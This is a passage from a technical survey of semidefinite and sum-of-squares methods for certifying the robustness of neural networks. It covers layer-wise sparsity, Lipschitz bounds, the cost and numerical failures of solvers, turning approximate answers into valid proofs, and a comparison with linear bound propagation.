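Newton and Papachristodoulou tested the split program on networks with random weights, using a four-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. They compared two versions, one with the lowest possible degree and one with degree-2 polynomial multipliers, which give degree-4 proofs for ReLU constraints. They also ran the program of Fazlyab and colleagues and an earlier version of their own method that does not use sparsity. For each method, they enlarged the network until a single program took more than 1,000 seconds.

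The clearest gain in accuracy came on a ReLU network with two inputs, two outputs and eight hidden layers of eight neurons. The lowest-degree version gave the same bounds as the program of Fazlyab and colleagues, while the degree-4 version gave much tighter bounds, close to the true range of outputs. Splitting the matrix into smaller blocks made the degree-4 version practical. With 66 variables for the inputs and hidden neurons, a full order-2 matrix has 2,278 rows, whereas a block for two neighbouring hidden layers has 153.

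Running time depended mainly on the width of the layers, because wider layers make each block larger, while extra layers only add more blocks. At degree 4, the number of rows in a block grows with the square of the width. With two neurons per layer, the degree-4 version could handle deeper networks than the method without sparsity, but not as deep as the program of Fazlyab and colleagues could. With eight neurons per layer, the degree-4 version's running time for ReLU networks grew steeply with depth. On networks with 100 layers, the method without sparsity exceeded the time limit once the layers had more than two neurons.

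The largest sigmoid network tested had ten layers of 50 neurons. The bounds were tight there too, but this random network's outputs hardly varied with its inputs, so it was probably an easy case. None of the networks had been trained on a task, and Newton and Papachristodoulou leave trained networks to future work.

### The pixels are the bottleneck

Splitting by layers helps much less with images. In the digit network with 784 pixels, the largest block contains the pixels and the first 200 neurons. At order 2, its matrix has 485,605 rows and would take up 1.9 terabytes, compared with 3.3 terabytes for the full matrix. A finer split can't solve the problem either, because each neuron in the first layer usually takes every pixel as input. Even a block with the 784 pixels and one neuron has a matrix with 309,291 rows. Chen and colleagues conclude that even the split version of order 2 is impractical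 for networks with about 1,000 inputs.

They therefore use order 2 for only a few of the variables. They aim to bound a network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change. Such a bound can certify that an image is safe. If changing every pixel by at most ε lowers the margin by at most Lε, an image with margin m is safe whenever ε < m/L. For example, with a margin of 3 and L = 10, the image is safe for every ε below 0.3.

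The gradient of a ReLU network is a product of its weight matrices and a set of switches, one per neuron. A switch u is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Chen and colleagues describe it exactly by

u(u − 1) = 0 and (u − ½)y ≥ 0,

where y is the neuron's input. Another variable t between −1 and 1 for each network input makes it possible to add up the absolute values of the partial derivatives. With one hidden layer, the objective consists of products of one t and one u. With two hidden layers, it contains products of three variables.

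Most constraints in this problem involve a single variable. Only those that tie a switch to its neuron's input involve many, and they are what makes the cliques so large. Chen and colleagues keep one order-1 matrix for all the variables and add small order-2 matrices for pairs of variables, with six rows each. They compare this with LipOpt, an earlier method based on linear programming that proves bounds by multiplying inequalities together. It replaces the exact description of a switch by 0 ≤ u ≤ 1. They also sampled gradients at random, which gives a lower limit on the true constant:

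| Network and method | Sparsest weights | Densest weights |
|---|---|---|
| **80 inputs, 80 neurons** | | |
| Order 1 with small order-2 matrices | 1.45 in 3 s | 2.68 in 10 s |
| LipOpt, degree 3 | 1.55 in 2 s | 4.68 in 71 s |
| LipOpt, degree 4 | 1.43 in 128 s | out of memory |
| Largest sampled value | 1.05 | 1.86 |
| **40 inputs, layers of 40 and 10 neurons** | | |
| Order 1 | 0.50 in 271 s | 2.05 in 174 s |
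| LipOpt, degree 3 | 0.56 in 4 s | 3.57 in 6 s |
| LipOpt, degree 4 | 0.29 in 322 s | out of memory |
| Largest sampled value | 0.20 | 0.62 |

With one hidden layer and dense weights, partially applying order 2 gives a bound at most 44% above the true constant and takes less time than the weaker linear program. With two hidden layers, the bound of 2.05 is 3.3 times the largest sampled value, so either the bound is loose or the sampling missed the steepest gradients. Each column comes from a single random network, so the exact ratios may not hold for other networks.

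### Between order 1 and order 2

The same research group later generalized this approach in *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021). The method starts from an order-1 program and adds order-2 matrices for chosen subsets of the variables. The level is the number of variables in each subset, and the depth is the number of subsets used for each constraint. Level 0 is the ordinary order-1 program. If a subset contains all n variables, the result is the full order-2 program.

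Moderately large subsets add surprisingly little computation. For the digit network with 1,134 variables, an order-2 matrix for 46 of them has 1,128 rows, slightly fewer than the order-1 matrix that the program requires anyway. However, there are far too many subsets of this size to include them all, and no known method is guaranteed to find the best ones.

Chen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing subsets on a different problem, Max-Cut, which is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between them. The program gives an upper bound on this number, so lower is better. They used two graphs, levels 4 and 6, and one or two subsets per constraint. Choosing the subsets at random gave the best bound in four of the eight settings, more often than any other rule, including one that used the solution of the order-1 program. But the differences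 between rules were small. On one graph the bounds ranged from 546.4 to 553.5 at level 4 with one subset, and from 522.0 to 525.2 at level 6 with two. Using larger subsets and more of them therefore improved the bound more than changing the rule for choosing them.

They also applied the method to robustness certification and Lipschitz constants, where it improved on the order-1 bounds. Random subsets may not work as well for networks as for Max-Cut, because the useful subsets may be quite specific. In the two-neuron example, all the false variance was in x₂, so a subset without x₂ would probably help little.

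Mai and colleagues limit the matrices differently, by fixing their maximum size in advance and raising the degree instead. Their method requires nonnegative variables. ReLU outputs are already nonnegative, and subtracting each pixel's lower bound makes the pixels nonnegative too.

The method builds on a theorem of George Pólya. The polynomial x² − xy + y² is positive for all positive x and y, but the minus sign hides this. Multiplying by x + y removes it:

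(x + y)(x² − xy + y²) = x³ + y³.

The right-hand side has only positive coefficients, so it is positive, and so is the original polynomial. Pólya showed that multiplying by a high enough power of the sum of the variables always gives positive coefficients if the original polynomial is homogeneous and is positive wherever all variables are nonnegative and not all zero. Mai and colleagues use a version that allows constraints. A linear program can search for such proofs, but it becomes numerically unstable at high powers. In one of their examples, the bound should rise towards 3 as the power increases, but it reached 2.74 at the 14th power and had fallen to 0.58 by the 18th because of rounding errors.

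To avoid this, they allow squares of sums of up to s monomials, which the program represents by positive semidefinite matrices with at most s rows. The bounds still converge to the true minimum as the power grows, whatever s the user chooses. On the 20-variable problem, their method took 9 seconds, compared with 342 for the ordinary order-2 program, and gave a better lower bound, −0.27 instead of −0.35. Its largest matrix had 20 rows instead of 231. On a sparse problem with 1,000 variables, the time fell from 56,360 seconds to 19, again with a better bound.

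Mai and colleagues tested their method on a small neural network with 13 inputs and hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, which sorts Boston house prices into three classes with 70% accuracy. At ε = 0.1 the method gave better bounds than the ordinary hierarchy, and they report speedups of several hundred times across this application and one other. The ordinary hierarchy is a weak baseline, since even its order-2 program is impractical for most networks. The result shows that proofs of high degree do not require large matrices, but this network has only 43 variables, compared with 1,134 for the digit network.

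### When degree 4 is exact

In *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (July 2026), Azuma, Kim and Yamashita prove that degree 4 always gives the true worst case for a class of networks with one hidden layer and upper and lower limits on each input. Their earlier paper covered layers in which no two neurons share an input. The new theorem allows undecided neurons to share inputs in pairs.

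The first step is to remove every neuron that is certain to stay on or off. Then draw a point for each undecided neuron and connect two neurons if they read a common input. The theorem requires that each neuron have at most one connection, so the graph consists of single neurons and separate pairs. For each pair there are three more conditions:

- The shared inputs must affect both neurons through the same weighted sum, up to a scaling factor. Azuma and colleagues call this a shared rank of at most 1.
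- Each neuron must also have private inputs that can turn it on or off, whatever the values of the shared inputs.
- The objective may depend directly on the inputs, since neurons that are always on pass them through linearly. It may do so only through the shared sum and through each neuron's own weighted sum of its private inputs.

Under these conditions, the order-2 program with a separate block for each pair and each single neuron is exact.

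The proof reduces each pair to single neurons. Let t be the shared sum, scaled to run from −1 to 1. Once t is fixed, the two neurons depend on different inputs and vary independently. At each value of t, the smallest convex region around a neuron's graph is a triangle, because the neuron's unshared inputs can still turn it on or off. The corners of this triangle move linearly with t, so the triangles at t = −1 and t = 1 determine all the others.

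The smallest convex region for the pair therefore consists of the points that satisfy the constraints of both neurons' regions, with the same t in both. By Farkas' lemma, a basic result on linear inequalities, every valid linear bound for the pair is a sum of bounds that each involve one neuron and t. Each of these bounds has a degree-4 proof by the earlier result for single neurons. Adding the proofs gives a certificate for the pair, and adding the certificates of all pairs and single neurons gives one for the network.

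Azuma and colleagues work through a network with four inputs between −1 and 1 and four neurons, whose inputs are

y₁ = u₁/2 + u₂,  y₂ = −u₁/2 + u₃,  y₃ = u₄,  y₄ = u₂ + 2.

The task is to maximize z₁ + 2z₂ − z₃ + z₄. The fourth neuron is always on because its input is at least 1. The first two share the input u₁, and each also has an input of its own that can outweigh u₁. The true maximum is 6.5, at u = (−1, 1, 1, −1), and a solver found a degree-4 certificate for this value with an error of about 10^−8. Relaxations that need less computation also come close in this example. The triangle relaxation gives 7 and the degree-2 program about 6.51, so degree 4 improves on degree 2 by less than 0.01.

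The theorem excludes almost every practical network. In an ordinary fully connected layer, every neuron takes every pixel as input, so any two undecided neurons are connected and violate the conditions, because neither has a private input. The theorem therefore covers such a layer only if at most one neuron is undecided. Among the networks of Raghunathan and colleagues, even the one with the fewest undecided neurons had about 100 on a typical image. In convolutional layers, each neuron takes only a small patch of the image as input, but these layers usually violate the conditions too, because the patches overlap and many neurons share the same patch.

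The condition on the objective is also hard to meet in larger networks. The worked example meets it because the fourth neuron contributes the term u₂, which is the first neuron's only private input. In a larger network, many neurons are always on, and together they contribute a weighted sum of all the inputs. If an undecided neuron has several private inputs, their weights in this sum must be proportional to the neuron's own weights, which would happen in a trained network only by coincidence.

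The networks that do qualify were already easy to verify. The pairs of neurons do not affect each other, and each pair has only four on/off patterns, so solving at most four small linear programs per pair gives the exact answer. The proof shows that a single linear program would also be enough if it included the right inequalities for each neuron. The advantage of degree 4 is that nobody has to find these inequalities first.

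Azuma and colleagues leave open the cases in which a neuron shares inputs with two or more others, even if the connections form no cycles. The case of shared rank 2 is also open. The two-neuron example has a shared rank of 2 and no private inputs, so the theorem does not determine whether degree 4 would close the example's gap.

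## Which solvers make it feasible, and can their answers be trusted?

Degree-4 programs are too large for image classifiers, so verifiers in practice use the degree-2 program. In 2018, solving even that program took about 25 minutes per image on networks with a few hundred neurons. Later solvers handle networks with up to 20,000 neurons or 100 classes, mostly by doing less computation than a general-purpose solver. They also stop at approximate answers, which are not yet proofs of robustness.

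### Why interior-point solvers run out of room

Raghunathan and colleagues used MOSEK, a commercial interior-point solver. Such a solver keeps the moment matrix positive definite (all eigenvalues above zero) by adding a penalty to the objective that grows without limit as any eigenvalue approaches zero. As the solver gradually lowers the penalty's weight, the solution moves towards the edge of the allowed set, where the optimum lies.

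Each step uses second derivatives and solves a system of linear equations with one unknown per constraint. The number of constraints can grow with the square of the matrix's size, as Hart (2026) points out in *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming*. For a matrix with n rows, the system then has about n⁴/4 coefficients, and solving it takes time proportional to n⁶. Doubling the network would multiply the memory by 16 and the time by 64. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons would need about 10 petabytes of memory.

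That is the worst case, but the degree-2 program has only a few constraints per neuron, and Zhang and colleagues give its complexity as n³ per step. The 2018 programs clearly needed less than the worst case, which would have required several terabytes of memory for a matrix with 1,285 rows. Raghunathan and colleagues solved such programs on a four-core processor. But even n³ is too much for convolutional networks with tens of thousands of neurons, because every step requires storing and factoring full matrices of that size.

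### Searching for multipliers only

Dathathri and colleagues search for the multipliers of a certificate without ever computing the moment matrix. They first rescale every pixel and neuron value to lie between −1 and 1, using limits computed in advance. They then pick a nonnegative multiplier for each constraint and subtract the multiplied constraints from the margin. This leaves a constant c plus a quadratic expression with a symmetric matrix Q, whose rows correspond to 1 and the N values.

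In an ordinary sum-of-squares proof this remainder would have to be a sum of squares plus a constant, which is a hard condition to maintain during a search. Dathathri and colleagues allow it to fail and charge for the failure. They add extra nonnegative multipliers κ₀, …, κ_N to the diagonal of Q. If the smallest eigenvalue is still negative, call it −δ; otherwise set δ = 0. The list (1, x₁, …, x_N) has N + 1 entries of size at most 1, so its squared length is at most N + 1, and therefore

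margin ≥ c − (κ₀ + … + κ_N) − (N + 1)δ.

This holds for every choice of nonnegative multipliers, so the search can stop at any time. To keep the multipliers nonnegative, the search only has to replace negative ones with zero.

To improve the bound, the method needs an eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue. The Lanczos algorithm finds one approximately by multiplying the matrix by a series of vectors. For a neural network, each product takes about twice as much computation as one ordinary forward and backward training pass, and the software used for training can compute it on a graphics processor. The method never stores the matrix, and its memory use grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The core of the program takes about 100 lines of code.

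The Lanczos estimate of the smallest eigenvalue is never below the true value, so it can make δ too small and the bound tighter than is justified. Dathathri and colleagues therefore use a full eigendecomposition for the final certificate. On a large convolutional network, this takes 5 minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos step.

They tested the method on 500 images per network:

| Images and network | ε | Withstood the attack | Certified |
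|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, ordinary training | 0.05 | 46.6% | 28.0% |
| Digits, fully connected, attack-trained | 0.1 | 84.0% | 79.2% |
| Digits, convolutional, 10,000 neurons | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Colour photographs, convolutional, 10,000 neurons | 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% |

Verifying an image took at most 15 minutes on one graphics processor for the fully connected networks, which have about 1,000 neurons, and up to 3 hours for the convolutional ones. On the convolutional digit network, a linear relaxation certified only 0.4% of the images.

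The solver accepts any quadratic objective, whereas a linear program needs a further relaxation to handle one. Dathathri and colleagues used this to certify that small changes to the input of an image decoder, a network that turns a short code into a picture, keep the picture's squared error below a threshold. For changes up to a tenth of the code's standard deviation, the share of cases certified nearly matched the share that withstood an attack.

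Loose bounds, rather than memory, now limit the size of the network. On small networks the new solver's bounds were only slightly worse than MOSEK's, so its search lost little tightness there. The gap between attack and certificate was wide on the photograph network with 20,000 neurons, and preliminary tests on larger networks gave still looser bounds. Dathathri and colleagues leave open whether a better relaxation or a better search would help more.

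### Factoring the moment matrix

Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, compress the moment matrix by writing it as UUᵀ, where U has one row per pixel or neuron, one more for the constant 1, and only r columns. A matrix of this form is always positive semidefinite, so that condition doesn't have to be enforced separately. Geometrically, each neuron's vector now has r dimensions. For 784 pixels and 200 neurons, the full matrix has 485,605 distinct entries, while U with ten columns has fewer than 10,000.

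When the vectors have dimension r = 1, they all lie on one line, and the problem is the original search for an attack. With r = n + 1, where n is the total number of pixels and neurons, it is the full semidefinite program. Every value in between gives a relaxation at least as tight as the full program. But the problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum. The value there can be higher than the relaxation's true minimum, so it can't serve as a lower bound on the margin.

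Chiu and Zhang get around this by using the fact that the problem has the same dual for every r. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run a standard nonlinear solver with a small r. Besides a solution, it returns a multiplier for each constraint.
2. Set any negative multipliers of inequalities to zero and compute the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that these multipliers produce.
3. If the eigenvalue is zero or only slightly negative, lower the bound by its size times R², where R² limits the total squared length of all the vectors. The result is a valid bound.
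4. If the eigenvalue is clearly negative, add a column to U. The eigenvector gives a direction in the new dimension that improves the solution, so the solver can start again from there.

In their tests, r never had to exceed 10. The procedure is guaranteed to end at the best bound only if r grows like √n and the solver does not get stuck at the corner of a ReLU. If the solver avoids these corners, the multipliers at a solution are unique, so those at the best solution prove that it is the best. In the tighter program of Zhang and colleagues, which also requires certain products to be nonnegative, the multipliers need not be unique, so the solver can find the best solution and still return multipliers that fail to certify it.

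Chiu and Zhang tested three digit networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, against attackers whose total change is limited in Euclidean length. They ran the method on a laptop, with and without limits on the hidden neurons. The table gives the number of certified images out of 1,000 and the average time per image:

| Training | Length of change | Withstood the attack | Certified without limits | Certified with limits |
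|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks | 1.0 | 774 | 757 in 28 s | 762 in 47 s |
| Against attacks | 1.5 | 471 | 392 in 20 s | 411 in 56 s |
| Against a linear relaxation | 1.0 | 755 | 708 in 29 s | 730 in 218 s |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 916 | 866 in 21 s | 911 in 128 s |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 485 | 187 in 30 s | 381 in 156 s |

For the attack-trained network and changes of length 1, only 12 of the 1,000 images remain undecided. But these networks are small, and Chiu and Zhang did not test convolutional ones.

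### One program for all wrong classes

Both methods solve a separate problem for each wrong class, which is tolerable for ten digits but not for a hundred types of object. The program of Boyer and colleagues, from July 2026, covers all wrong classes at once, using variables that select the most dangerous one. It first drops any wrong class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another wrong class.

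The program also removes neurons whose state is certain. It deletes those that are always off and replaces each one that is always on with a weighted sum of neurons in the layer before, going further back if some of those are always on too. After this replacement, the ReLU equation of a later neuron z may contain the product of z and a value x from several layers earlier. Boyer and colleagues split the moment matrix into blocks for neighbouring layers, so no block has an entry for zx.

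They bound such products instead. If z is at most U and x is at least l, then (U − z)(x − l) cannot be negative, which gives

zx ≤ Ux + lz − Ul.

The right-hand side is linear, so the program can use it without the missing entry. The other limits give three similar inequalities. Replacing the ReLU equation with these inequalities allows smaller matrices but loosens the relaxation.

Boyer and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones that solve one program per wrong class. All three methods use the split matrices and the triangle's upper edge. The slower of the earlier methods also adds 10% of the available products of known inequalities, while the new method can add 60% to 100% of them.

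| Network | All classes at once | One per class, with products | One per class, without products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 9 layers of 100, ε = 0.026 | 25 of 96, 98 min | 41 of 96, 62 min | 41 of 96, 9 min |
| Digits, 9 layers of 200, ε = 0.015 | 71 of 100, 84 min | 56 of 100, 203 min | 56 of 100, 15 min |
| Photographs, 100 classes, ε = 0.001 | 121 of 139, 35 min | 26 h for one image | 20 h for one image |

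The times are per image, on a machine with 64 processor cores. On digits the new method is not the fastest, and on the first network it certifies fewer images than either older method. Boyer and colleagues attribute part of that loss to the removal of neurons, which has a larger effect in this smaller network. The new method has a clear advantage with 100 classes, where the older methods are impractical. Even there it certifies a modest number of images, because the network classified only 139 of 1,000 correctly. In a further test with up to 67 classes, the new method's running time stayed roughly constant as classes were added, while that of the older method with products rose steeply.

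Removing the always-on neurons cut the time by more than 60% when they outnumbered the undecided neurons by at least 1.5 to 1. Boyer and colleagues suggest using the program inside branch and bound, where each split settles more neurons and shrinks the matrices further.

### Letting a language model choose the monomials

Another way to save time is to guess which monomials a proof needs. Pelleriti, Spiegel and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Sum-of-Squares*, trained a Transformer to do this. In their example, 4x₁⁴ + 12x₁²x₂² + 9x₂⁴ + 1, the standard Gram matrix has six rows, one for each monomial of degree at most 2. Three rows are enough because the polynomial equals (2x₁² + 3x₂²)² + 1, which uses only 1, x₁² and x₂².

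Multiplying out a short list of monomials with a random positive semidefinite matrix gives a polynomial with a known short proof. The training set contains more than 100 million polynomials made this way. Given a new polynomial, the Transformer predicts a list of monomials, and a simple check adds more if some term of the polynomial cannot be a product of two entries in the list. A semidefinite solver then uses the list to search for a proof.

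If the method finds no proof with its current list of monomials, it extends the list and tries again. It chooses what to add by renaming the variables in several ways, running the Transformer on each version and ranking the monomials by how often they appear in the outputs. In the worst case it ends up with the full list. A wrong guess therefore slows the method by at most a constant factor, and it cannot produce a false proof. Pelleriti and colleagues report speedups of more than 100 times over standard solvers, and they tested polynomials with up to 100 variables.

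Nobody yet knows how much this would help with neural networks. The polynomials in these tests are nonnegative everywhere, whereas a network proof also needs multipliers for thousands of constraints. At degree 2 the list contains only 1, the pixels and the neurons, so there is little to guess. At degree 4 the list for the digit network is so long that a good guess could save a lot of computation, but that network also has more than ten times as many variables as the largest polynomials in these tests.

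### When the program has no interior

All these timings assume that the solver reaches an answer, but Ueda and colleagues found that interior-point solvers often fail on deep networks, even when the layers are very narrow. They trace the failures to a loss of strict feasibility. A semidefinite program is strictly feasible if at least one allowed matrix is positive definite, and interior-point solvers work by moving through such matrices.

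The simplest cause is a neuron that is always off. If its lower and upper limits, l and u, are both zero, the constraint (z − l)(z − u) ≤ 0 becomes z² ≤ 0. Every allowed moment matrix then has a zero on its diagonal, so it cannot be positive definite.

The same neuron shows what happens to the proofs. Suppose we want to prove that z is at most some small number δ, using only z² ≤ 0. The identity

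δ − z = (√δ − z/(2√δ))² + (1/(4δ)) · (−z²)

does it for every δ > 0. The multiplier of the constraint is 1/(4δ), so a bound of one millionth needs a multiplier of 250,000. For δ = 0 there is no proof of this kind at all. The bounds come as close to the truth as we like, but no single certificate reaches it, and a solver looking for the best one pursues multipliers that grow without end.

Ueda and colleagues explain the problem in terms of strong duality. An interior-point solver identifies an optimum when the best proof and the worst pseudodistribution have almost the same value, but without strict feasibility the two values can differ. This is slightly too pessimistic for network verification, because they also prove that the allowed moment matrices are bounded in size, and by a standard theorem this makes the two values agree in the limit. As in the example, though, there may be no best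 proof, and rounding errors then become serious.

Neurons known to be off are easy to delete, and Ueda and colleagues always did this first. Their networks had 20 neurons per layer, and they reduced the images to 5 × 5 pixels so that the solver could work with 512-bit numbers (about 150 decimal digits). After the deletion, they measured how much interior was left by computing the largest value that the smallest eigenvalue of an allowed matrix can take. On MNIST, this value averaged 2 × 10⁻⁵ for two layers and fell to 4 × 10⁻⁹ for eight. The solver finished 98% of the cases at eight layers, 18% at ten, 2% at twelve and none at sixteen. Results on a dataset of clothing images were similar.

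At ten layers the computed value was slightly negative. The true value cannot be negative, because the matrix of any real input already gives zero, so the result shows only that the interior had become too thin to measure. The theoretical explanation is also incomplete. Ueda and colleagues argue that some neurons are always off but are not detected in preprocessing. Such a neuron still has a positive upper limit in the program, however, so its diagonal entry need not be zero. They also prove that a single neuron with very small weights and a small constant forces the smallest eigenvalue to be small. Deeper networks have more chances to contain such a neuron.

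### Five remedies

Ueda and colleagues then tried five ways of restoring the interior, on full-size MNIST images and with ordinary precision. They counted a case as solved if the primal and dual objective values agreed to within 10⁻⁶. Each entry covers 50 cases.

| Program | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 98% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Split by layers, with triangle edges | 82% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
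| Allow each ReLU equation an error of 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 24% |
| Widen the ReLU to a leaky ReLU | 82% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescale the moment matrix | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescale the network's weights | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Remove the limits on hidden neurons | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |

A leaky ReLU lets a small part of a negative input through, here 1%, and the widened constraint allows every value between the ReLU and the leaky ReLU. That region still contains the true ReLU, so a positive bound is still a proof of robustness. The same is true of the error of 0.01 and of removing the limits. Rescaling only changes the solver's units, and it helped little.

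Allowing an error in the ReLU equations made the bounds noticeably worse. Ueda and colleagues report that removing the limits barely changed the bounds and solved 88% of the cases on which both older programs had failed. They conclude that researchers copied these limits from linear programming, where the triangle relaxation requires them, and that the limits do more harm than good in a semidefinite program.

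### Are limits on the hidden neurons useful or harmful?

This conclusion seems to contradict the 2018 experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues. Their program failed on more than 90% of the images without limits on the hidden neurons, and on about 20% with them.

Part of the conflict disappears once we separate the relaxation's exact value from the value the solver reaches. Adding a true constraint can only improve the exact value, but in the same network it can also remove the interior and stop the solver from getting near that value. The two groups still disagree about how much the limits improve the bound, but they measured different things.

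Ueda and colleagues averaged the change in the bound over the cases that every method solved. The leaky ReLU program solved 4% of the cases at ten layers and none beyond, so almost all the cases in this average come from networks of up to eight layers, with 20 neurons per layer. It is weak evidence about the deep networks for which they recommend removing the limits. A small average change in the bound can also change the verdict on many images if their margins are close to zero. Raghunathan and colleagues instead counted verdicts, on networks with layers of up to 500 neurons.

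In Chiu and Zhang's experiments, the benefit varied a lot even within one architecture. For the attack-trained network and changes of length 1, the limits added 5 certified images to the 757 certified without them. For the ordinary network and changes of length 0.7, they raised the number from 187 to 381. Across the three networks, the limits also multiplied the average time per image by between 1.4 and 7.5.

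The threat model probably explains why the effect was so much larger in 2018. A fictitious attack depends on false variance in the pixels. If the total change has Euclidean length at most 1, the pixel variances sum to at most 1, but if each of 784 pixels may move by 0.1, each can have a variance of 0.01, for a total of 7.84. In the second case, the first layer passes far more false variance to the next, and only limits on the hidden neurons directly reduce it.

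So the two findings are compatible. The limits matter most for wide networks and for attackers who may change every pixel, and they are most dangerous with deep networks and interior-point solvers. Someone who is unsure can run the program with and without the limits and keep the better bound, since both are valid. Solvers that work only with the multipliers avoid much of the problem because they never need a positive definite moment matrix. Ueda and colleagues expect these solvers to converge even more poorly without an interior. That may be true, but poorly converged multipliers still give a valid bound.

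Good certificates can still be possible when the feasible set has no interior. Ueda and colleagues tested one case on each of four networks from earlier research and found that the smallest eigenvalue was at or near zero in every case. Three of the networks come from Chiu and Zhang, who certified nearly every image that withstood the attack at the smaller radii, although for a different threat model. The fourth has nine layers of 100 neurons. At that size, Boyer and colleagues certified 41 of 96 images with the split program.

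### Turning an approximate answer into a proof

A solver that fails to converge leaves an image uncertified, which makes the verifier less useful but not unsound. The danger is a solver that appears to succeed but reports a slightly too high bound.

Chen's small example from the definition of sum-of-squares proofs shows how this can happen. The minimum of x₁x₂ on the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 is −½, and the exact proof gives the disc constraint the multiplier ½. Suppose that a solver returns 0.4999 instead, together with the bound −0.4999. This bound is false. What remains after subtracting the bound and the multiplied constraint is

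0.4999x₁² + x₁x₂ + 0.4999x₂²,

and its Gram matrix has the eigenvalue −0.0001. A solver with a tolerance of 0.001 would accept it as positive semidefinite.

On the disc, x₁² + x₂² is at most 1, so the remainder is at least −0.0001. Lowering the bound by 0.0001 corrects it to −0.5. Dathathri et al. and Chiu and Zhang do the same for networks when they lower the bound by the size of the negative eigenvalue times N + 1 or R². For the digit network with 1,134 rescaled values, an eigenvalue of −10⁻⁶ lowers the bound by about 0.001. Without rescaling, the neurons can take large values and R² may be much larger. If R² were 100,000, the same eigenvalue would lower the bound by 0.1, enough to lose some certificates.

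The repair works only for the multipliers. An approximate pseudodistribution, however accurate, gives no lower bound on the margin, because another pseudodistribution may give a smaller margin. Ueda and colleagues found cases in which answers from MOSEK, an off-the-shelf solver, violated equality constraints by about 10⁻⁶, and they note that one of its settings permits slightly negative eigenvalues. A positive bound from such a solver is good evidence of robustness, but it becomes a proof only after someone has checked and repaired the multipliers.

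The last source of error is rounding in the eigenvalue computation. The full eigendecomposition that Dathathri and colleagues use avoids the error of the Lanczos method but still uses floating-point arithmetic. For a complete proof, one can round the multipliers to fractions and check the Gram matrix in exact arithmetic, or subtract a proven bound on the rounding error. Hart mentions a checker for positive semidefinite matrices that Martin-Dorel and Roux verified in the proof assistant Rocq, though it covers only a restricted class of programs.

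Hart verified a whole solver, apparently for the first time. Hart wrote the solver by hand in Rust, then directed Claude to produce the proof in Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs. The solver uses a first-order method that alternates between updating the multipliers and removing the negative eigenvalues of a matrix. The theorem is that if the solver stops normally, its answer nearly satisfies the conditions for an optimum, with small errors in the constraints and a small difference between the two objective values.

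This does not yet amount to a robustness certificate. The proof treats every floating-point operation as exact, because Verus has little support for rounding and Hart wanted to establish the mathematical behaviour of the code first. It also does not show that the solver terminates. The multipliers would still have small errors and need the same repair as before. For network verification it is simpler to leave the solver unverified and check only its output. This requires expanding one polynomial and testing one matrix.

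### Real numbers and real networks

Even an exact certificate describes a network that computes with real numbers, without rounding. The network in use rounds after every operation, and its scores can depend on the order in which the hardware adds terms. A certificate that the margin is at least 10⁻⁷ therefore does not guarantee that the running program gives the right answer.

The rounding error in a single neuron is easy to bound. In the common 32-bit format, each operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a sum of 784 products can be off by about 5 × 10⁻⁵ times the sum of their absolute values. Later layers can amplify this error, so a careful verifier would carry it through the network the same way it carries the bounds on the neurons' values. If the certified margin is larger than the total error, the certificate also holds for the program that runs the network. A verifier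 can allow for the error by requiring the margin to exceed some positive threshold instead of zero.

The alternative is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on such code. They worked reasonably well on single layers and activation functions but solved less than 10% of the cases on whole networks. The largest networks they could handle had 64 to 512 neurons, compared with the 20,000 neurons that Dathathri and colleagues reached by reasoning about real numbers.

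## How does it compare with linear bound propagation and branch and bound?

Most leading verifiers pass linear bounds through the network, which takes little computation, and never solve a semidefinite program. When the resulting bound is too loose, they split the problem into cases and bound each case separately.

### Linear bounds, one layer at a time

Linear bound propagation starts from the margin, which is a linear function of the neurons in the last hidden layer, and replaces each neuron by a linear function of its input. For an undecided neuron with input y between l and u and output z, two lines enclose the ReLU:

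αy ≤ z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. A neuron that raises the margin gets the lower line, and a neuron that reduces the margin gets the upper line, so the result never exceeds the true margin. Each y is a weighted sum of the neurons one layer further back, so the margin now has a lower bound that is linear in those neurons, and the same step can be repeated. At the pixels, the bound is a₁x₁ + … + a_dx_d + c. If each pixel may move by ε, the bound is lowest when every pixel moves against the sign of its coefficient, which lowers it by ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|). The limits l and u come from running the same procedure on every hidden neuron, starting with the first layer.

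The choice of α can decide whether the bound proves robustness. For example, a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and one neuron z = max(x, 0) might have the margin z − x/2 + 0.2. Replacing z by its lower bound αx gives (α − ½)x + 0.2, whose lowest value is 0.2 − |α − ½|. This is −0.3 when α is 0 or 1, and 0.2, the true minimum, when α = ½. The original method, CROWN, picks α by a rule of thumb. Its successor, α-CROWN, improves α by gradient ascent, which can stop at any time because every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

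These computations suit graphics processors because the backward pass consists mainly of multiplications by the network's weight matrices, which these chips do quickly. One pass can handle many neurons, wrong classes and images together, and no step requires factoring a large matrix. The resulting certificate is a very simple analogue of a sum-of-squares proof. It has degree 1 and adds up linear inequalities multiplied by nonnegative constants.

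### Splitting into cases

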